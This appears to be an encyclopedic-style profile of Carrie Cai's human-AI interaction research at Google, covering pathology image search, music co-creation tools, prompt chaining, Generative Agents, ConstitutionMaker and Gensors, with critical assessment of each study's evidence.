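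When a search gave surprising results, the pathologists could not tell whether the algorithm had made a mistake or had detected something they had missed. One said, "Now I'm questioning myself," after SMILY kept returning images of an unexpected condition. To find out, pathologists cropped out the feature they suspected of misleading the algorithm and searched again, using controls meant for steering the search to work out how it behaved. Cai and colleagues argue that transparency researchers, who had concentrated on generating explanations for people to read, should also give people ways to run such tests themselves.

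The same controls could mislead a doctor who expects a certain grade and keeps refining until the results agree. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation into it". The researchers propose that the software could point out refinements the user has not tried, or alert them when evidence builds up for a different diagnosis. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI 2019.

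### What doctors ask about an AI assistant

Doctors who use SMILY make the diagnosis themselves. Google was also developing an assistant that marks suspected cancer on prostate tissue and grades it. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Samantha Winter, David Steiner, Lauren Wilcox and Terry studied what doctors should know before they start using such an assistant. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions.

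The pathologists wanted more than explanations of individual predictions, the focus of much interpretability research. They asked about the model's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had optimised it for, and whether it tended to grade severely or leniently. They also wanted to know which doctors had labelled its training data, since those doctors' standards would shape its grades. Pathologists already know several of these things about colleagues whose second opinions they seek. When they know that a colleague grades severely, they can allow for it, and they wanted to be able to do the same with the software.

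These interviews show what doctors ask for, which may not be what helps them most. The team used the answers to write training material for 20 pathologists who were about to try the assistant. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that the questions also led to changes in the model, because engineers had to examine how it handled cases that doctors find hard, and retrained it on some of them. The paper won the best case study award at CHI 2021.

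Software developers new to machine learning also lacked a general understanding of it. *Software Developers Learning Machine Learning* (Cai and Guo, 2019) analysed 645 survey responses from users of TensorFlow.js, a Google toolkit for running models in a web browser. Of the 232 people who described their hurdles, 42% mentioned weak mathematics or a poor grasp of the concepts. Cai wrote the paper with Philip Guo, her former co-author on WaitChatter, and it won a best paper award at VL/HCC, a conference on programming languages and tools designed around people.

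### Steering a music model

Cai, who plays the piano and composes, also worked on how AI could help composers, with Terry, Anna Huang, Andy Coenen and Ryan Louie, a PAIR intern from Northwestern University. Unlike doctors, who aim for a correct diagnosis, composers have only their own idea of what the music should be, and an AI system that writes a fine piece by itself may not help them realise it.

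They began by watching novices use a popular music model. *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model overwhelmed people with the amount of music it produced at once and frustrated them because the same request could bring a different result each time.

The team built Cococo, a web-based music editor, around an existing model. Users can restrict the AI to one voice, such as the bass line, or to a few bars. Sliders make the new music more or less like an existing example, or push it in a general direction. In a workshop paper, *Cococo*, Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020) found that the tools gave novices more control, more confidence in their own ability and a stronger sense that the music was theirs. That sense of ownership does not show whether listeners would like the music more. People tended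 to build a piece bit by bit, and Magenta, Google's research project on AI and music, reports that this helped them understand each part better than if the AI had written everything at once.

Experienced users also had to break up the work. For *AI Song Contest* (2020), Huang, Cai and three colleagues studied 13 teams of musicians and developers, 61 people in all, who were trying to write songs with AI. Many teams took a modular approach instead of having one model produce the whole song. Cai also studied people composing together with AI in *AI as Social Glue*, written with Mia Suh, Emily Youngblom and Terry. Cai lists the paper as an honourable mention at CHI 2021.

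In October 2020, Cai and Huang spoke to MIT Technology Review about giving users more control over AI, for an article that used pop songwriting to show why AI is hard to work with. Cai explained her reasoning in a 2022 Google interview, *Go with the flow state*. She said some models could by then write music that sounded like Bach, but this "doesn't mean humans can always make beautiful music using AI". When she composes, she might want a cheerful opening, then rising tension and a sombre end, and she found it difficult to express such a plan to an AI system. On her Google research page, Cai says more generally that designers should build AI systems to "augment human agency".

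Her argument is strongest for people who already have something particular in mind, like a composer with a plan or a pathologist with a diagnosis to rule out. Someone who just needs background music for a video may be happy with whatever the model produces, but will want some control if the first result is wrong.

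## Steering large language models, and her present role (2021–2026)

The controls that Cai and her colleagues built for pathologists and composers each steered a model that did one task. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, answers a written prompt with text and can do many tasks, from translation to storytelling. In 2021, people steered it mainly by how they worded the prompt. If the reply was poor, they could reword the prompt or run it again, but they had little way of knowing which would help.

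### Prompt chaining

Tongshuang Wu of the University of Washington took up this problem as an intern at Google, with Cai and Michael Terry. Their paper *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) proposed prompt chaining, which splits a task into steps and feeds the output of one prompt into the next. They took the idea from crowdsourcing, where organisers divide large jobs into microtasks for online workers, and cited Cai's 2016 study of microtask order. While crowdsourcing works around people's limited time and attention, chaining had to work around the weaknesses of LLMs, which at the time reasoned poorly over several steps, repeated themselves in long texts and reacted unpredictably to small changes in wording.

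Wu and colleagues reviewed 73 demonstrations of LLMs and picked out eight operations that a model could usually manage in one run:

- *Checking the input.* Classification assigns text to a category, such as questions that have an answer and questions that do not.
- *Getting new material.* A factual query asks for a fact, generation asks for a piece of creative writing, and ideation asks for a list of ideas.
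- *Reorganising the input.* Information extraction picks out details, such as the airport codes for a trip. Rewriting changes the form of a text, for example from first person to third. Splitting turns a paragraph into a list of points, and composing turns the points back into a paragraph.

Their main example starts with some blunt feedback on a speaker called Alex, who puts too much text on slides, wanders from topic to topic and does not engage the audience. The task is to turn this into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. When the researchers put the whole task into one prompt, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph that did not give concrete suggestions for all three problems. Their chain does the same job in three steps:

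1. *Split.* The model extracts the three problems from the feedback.
2. *Ideate.* The model runs separately on each problem and lists suggestions, such as using more graphics.
3. *Compose.* The model receives all the problems and suggestions and writes the paragraph.

The same model does every step. In step 2 it handles each problem separately, so its suggestions for one cannot affect its suggestions for another. The user can also edit the lists between steps, for example by deleting a weak suggestion to keep it out of the final paragraph.

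Twenty people at a large software company, half of whom had never written a prompt, tried the system. Each did one task twice, once with a chain and once with a plain text box that ran the same model, Google's LaMDA. Ten rewrote Alex's feedback, and the other ten made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Two judges compared each participant's two results without knowing which was which. One judge preferred the result from the chain 85% of the time, and the other preferred it 80% of the time.

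Participants felt more in control with the chain than with the text box (6.2 out of 7, against 4.5) and said it helped them more in thinking through the task (6.0 against 3.6). With the text box, they reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time, compared with 36% with the chain. When they did make changes using the chain, they mostly refined the model's text (77%, against 41% with the text box). They were more likely to throw the text away when using the text box. Five people went off task with the text box, including one who wanted to know more about a suspicious man in a sentence the model had written.

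The blind comparison is good evidence that the chains improved the results. However, the researchers had designed both chains in advance, for tasks they chose because a single prompt handled them badly. Participants therefore received a sensible plan along with the new interface, and the plan may account for some of the benefit. Nine of the twenty found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and three preferred the text box for trying things out. Wu and colleagues also warn that a task whose parts depend on each other can lose coherence when it is split.

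Newer models follow several instructions at once much better than LaMDA did, so chaining would probably improve quality less today. The gain in control should last longer, because users can correct an intermediate step only if they can see it.

The paper appeared at CHI 2022, and a companion project, *PromptChainer* (2022), let people build their own chains through visual programming. On 12 November 2024, according to Patent Leaderboard, a website that compiles US patent records, Cai, Wu and Terry received US patent 12141556 for chaining language models. It was Cai's only US patent up to the end of 2025.

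### Prototyping with prompts

LLMs also changed how designers could try out AI features. Designers had often needed engineers to collect data and train a model first, but now they could write a prompt and see what happened. Cai, Ellen Jiang, Kristen Olson, Terry and others studied this way of working in *PromptMaker*, which Cai lists as an honourable mention among the case studies at CHI 2022. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Cai co-wrote, cites it as finding that prompting greatly sped up prototyping, but that people struggled to phrase prompts, choose good examples and judge how well a prompt was working.

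At its I/O conference in May 2023, Google launched MakerSuite, a tool for developers to prototype with its language models. PromptMaker was probably a forerunner, since it has a similar name and purpose and Cai includes the MakerSuite launch in her own news.

Cai and her colleagues later brought prompts into the tools that designers already used. Her Google Research staff page describes two of these projects. PromptInfuser connects parts of a mock-up in the design program Figma to LLM prompts, so that the mock-up partly works. Fourteen professional designers felt it helped them communicate a product idea and anticipate problems with the interface. MobileMaker (2024) puts prototypes on phones, where testers can use them in daily life and change them by describing what they want. In a study with 16 people, it helped uncover unexpected inputs and situations that the AI misread. Testers felt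 more involved because they could make changes, but this may also have led them to suggest only changes that the tool could make.

### Generative Agents

Cai's next project used an LLM to simulate people. Joon Sung Park of Stanford led it, and his co-authors included Michael Bernstein, one of Cai's former mentors. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues populated a small town in a video game with 25 characters controlled by ChatGPT. Each character, or agent, began with a one-paragraph description. One, for example, was a helpful pharmacist who lives with his wife and son.

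An LLM can produce plausible behaviour for a single moment, but behaviour also has to make sense over time. When the researchers gave the model only a student's background and the time of day, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. They added three parts to the model to address this.

The first is memory. The software records everything an agent does or notices, in plain English. The full record is too long for a prompt, so the software scores each memory and includes only the best ones:

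score = recency + importance + relevance

It scales each term from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last used the memory. For importance, the LLM rates each event from 1 to 10 when it happens, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation, using embeddings like those SMILY used for images. If someone asks about the weekend, yesterday's party invitation might score 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1 and rank above this morning's breakfast, at 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

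The second part, reflection, draws conclusions from memories. Two or three times a day, when enough important things have happened, the LLM generates three questions from the agent's latest 100 memories and answers them from the record. The answers are then stored as memories too. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, the student Klaus at first chose a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, but with reflection he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

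The third part is planning. The LLM sketches each agent's day in five to eight pieces, then breaks these into hour-long blocks and then into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Agents can change their plans in response to events, such as meeting a friend.

To find out how much each part mattered, the researchers interviewed the agents after two days of game time, with some of the parts switched off. They also paid online workers to answer in character after studying an agent's life. One hundred other people ranked the answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with a system made for video-game players, in which a higher rating means winning more often.

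| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.9 |
| Agent without reflection | 26.9 |
| Agent without reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Human workers in character | 23.0 |
| Agent without memory, reflection or planning | 21.2 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. Removing memory hurt performance most. Planning seems to matter least, but interviews test it poorly because a plan mainly keeps a whole day consistent, and the researchers did not rerun the town without planning. The table also does not show that the agents outdid people in general, because the human answers came from ordinary online workers and Park and colleagues did not intend them as the best a person could do.

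The town's best-known event was a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding it, and she and others spread the word until 12 more agents had heard. Five of the 12 came, three said they were too busy, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go. According to the abstract, all this came from a single suggestion by the user, but the researchers had also written into the description of another agent, Maria, that she had a crush on Klaus, and she then invited him.

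The agents also made odd mistakes. Some started going to the bar for lunch, and others walked into an occupied bathroom or a closed shop. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The agents were too agreeable as well, probably because developers train chatbots to be polite. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her, and she gradually adopted other agents' interests.

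The paper won a best paper award at UIST 2023. In *Press*, Cai lists coverage of it in Nature and Ars Technica. It also started a line of research. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates city travel, credits it with the foundational design and lists later uses in economics, opinion polling and crisis management. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of about 13,000 people at a university graduation, made for emergency planners. Researchers had built societies of a million agents by 2026, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

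The main objection to such uses is that believable behaviour need not be accurate. Park's raters judged whether an answer suited a fictional character, so they had no real person to compare it with. A planner needs to know what an actual crowd would do, and a simulation could get that wrong even if every agent in it seemed lifelike. A larger simulation does not solve this, since a million agents can share the same bias. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), a study that built its own agents, warns that they may reason more rationally than people, become alike over long runs, or repeat real events from the model's training data. Most of these problems don't matter for game characters.

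Park and colleagues argue that simulated people should complement rather than replace real participants in design work. They also recommend tuning agents so that users are less likely to form inappropriate attachments to them, and keeping logs to reduce the risk of deepfakes and personalised persuasion.

### Principles for chatbots

ConstitutionMaker, from later in 2023, is for people who want to customise a chatbot. A user who dislikes a reply can complain to the bot, but has to do so again in every new conversation. Petridis and colleagues wanted to turn such reactions into lasting rules, which they call principles. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a method that rewrites a model's replies to follow written principles and then trains the model on the rewritten versions. ConstitutionMaker adds the principles to the chatbot's prompt instead of training the model.

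The tool shows three possible replies at each turn. Users can praise, criticise or rewrite one, and an LLM turns their feedback into a principle. The tool also suggests reasons for the praise or criticism, because people often know they dislike a reply before they can explain why. For example, when a travel bot produced a week's itinerary for Japan straight away, one participant complained that it had ignored the user's interests. The tool turned the complaint into a rule to ask about interests before giving an itinerary.

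Fourteen professionals each spent 20 minutes with ConstitutionMaker and 20 with a simpler version that showed one reply and left them to write the principles themselves. Twelve preferred ConstitutionMaker. They wrote more principles with it (6.8 on average, against 4.4), found the work less mentally demanding (3.0 out of 7, against 5.2) and felt their principles guided the bot better (5.8 against 4.0). They mostly wrote rules to correct bad behaviour when using the simpler version, but with ConstitutionMaker they most often praised a reply they liked, probably because seeing three replies helped them notice things they might otherwise have missed.

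More principles do not necessarily make a better chatbot, though. One person told a bot to give at least ten recommendations and later to give only one, and it alternated between the two. After another person praised a bot for asking about budgets, it asked about nothing else before recommending a destination. The researchers also note that a model may stop following older principles as the list grows. They suggest using an LLM to look for conflicts between principles and testing chatbots on simulated users, for which they cite *Generative Agents*.

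### Sensors that people define themselves

An ordinary smart camera can detect a pet in the kitchen, but not a toddler getting into mischief, which means different things in different homes. *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM that accepts images as well as text to let people define sensors for such situations in their own words. Cai is the last of the paper's seven authors.

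They first asked six designers to make sensors by writing a single prompt, and found that people had trouble expressing what they wanted and anticipating situations that might confuse the model. Gensors therefore splits the question into criteria, much as a prompt chain splits a task. For a cluttered desk, one criterion might be whether objects cover most of the surface and another whether any of them are unrelated to work. A fast model checks all the criteria at once, and a more capable one weighs the answers to reach a verdict. Users can instead require that all the criteria hold, or at least one. Gensors also proposes criteria, derives new ones from pictures the user has labelled, and suggests tests, such as adding an object to the scene.

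Twelve employees of the researchers' institution made a desk-clutter sensor and a toddler-safety sensor at home, one with Gensors and the other by editing a single prompt. When editing the prompt, they tended to add exceptions until they lost track of what was working. One participant, after repeatedly trying to make the model focus on part of her desk, said, "I've gone too far down this rabbit hole". With Gensors, participants could see which criterion had failed and change only that one. They rated Gensors higher for control (6.3 out of 7, against 4.5), for understanding what the model could detect (6.1 against 4.2) and for expressing their requirements (6.4 against 4.2).

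Like most HCI studies of their size, the Gensors and ConstitutionMaker studies could reliably detect only large differences. Participants also rated Gensors 1.3 points higher for testing their sensors, but even that difference was not statistically significant. The participants in both studies were technology professionals who used a new tool for less than half an hour, so the results provide little evidence about how other people would manage or whether anyone would keep using the tools.

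The larger gap in the evidence is that both studies' main results are people's own ratings. The researchers report no independent test of whether the chatbots served users better or the sensors gave fewer wrong answers. For a toddler-safety sensor, missed dangers matter far more than a parent's sense of control, which could even lead the parent to trust the sensor too much. A blind comparison like the one in *AI Chains* would have helped.

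Liu and colleagues expect people to need this kind of help even as models improve. That seems right for personal requirements, since even a perfect model would need a person to specify which objects they consider clutter.

### Her post and public roles

Cai's 2023 papers list her affiliation as Google Research, and *Gensors*, from March 2025, lists it as Google DeepMind. On her website, Cai describes herself as a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind and as manager and area lead for human-AI interaction in PAIR. The site's latest news item dates from July 2023, so *Gensors* is the more recent dated evidence that she works at Google DeepMind.

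She has given keynote talks on making algorithms transparent at IUI in March 2020, on visualization in biomedical AI at the IEEE's visualization conference in October 2022, and on trust and reliance in teams of people and AI at CHI in April 2023. In July 2023, she was serving on an advisory panel on generative AI for the Pulitzer Prize Board.
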